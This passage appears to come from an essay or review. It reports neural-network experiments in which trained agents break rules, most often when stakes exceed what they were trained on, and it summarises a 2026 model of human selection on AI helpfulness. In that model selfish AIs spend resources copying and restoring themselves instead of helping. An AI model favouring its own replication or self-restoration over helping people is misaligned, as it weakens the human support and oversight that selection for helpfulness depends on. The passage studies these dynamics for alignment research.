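Tests with small neural networks gave similar results. After about 21 task-only episodes per situation, a network that kept practising on its whole history broke rules 12% of the time. Networks that learned only from the latest episode broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four such episodes. Networks trained by reinforcement to repeat rewarded actions always followed the rules at task values they had already met, but broke them in 69% to 83% of cases when the task was worth twice as much as any they had met. This last result is a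 reason to want an innate drive as well as a learned habit, though these networks are far simpler than language models, let alone brains.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection by humans favours AI that helps them. Helping takes resources that an AI could use to copy itself. If the benefits only make humanity richer, rival AIs share in them and helping gives no advantage, so people have to direct their support to the AIs that help. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with relatedness replaced by targeting accuracy, which is the chance that a helpful AI gets support minus the chance that a selfish one does. If those chances are 90% and 10%, the accuracy is 0.8. When helping takes 10% of an AI's resources, the support must then be worth at least 12.5% of them for selection to favour helping every time.

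Some helping can survive without such rewards if people restore helpful AIs after a failure that hits all copies at once. Suppose such a failure happens in 2% of generations and helping still takes 10% of resources. If targeting is perfect and the AI can't restore itself, the fastest-growing line helps 20% of the time. With the 90% and 10% chances, this falls to about 8%.

Dogs are a partial precedent for selection by humans. People have long influenced which dogs breed, and most dogs now seek human company. But dogs still rely on people for food and shelter, and Lo and Zhao find that selection for helpfulness depends on this kind of reliance. It also depends on people continuing to make the effort to judge who deserves support, which each person is tempted to leave to others. With the same 90% and 10% chances, selection stops favouring any help once the AI can restore itself about 6% as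 well as people can.
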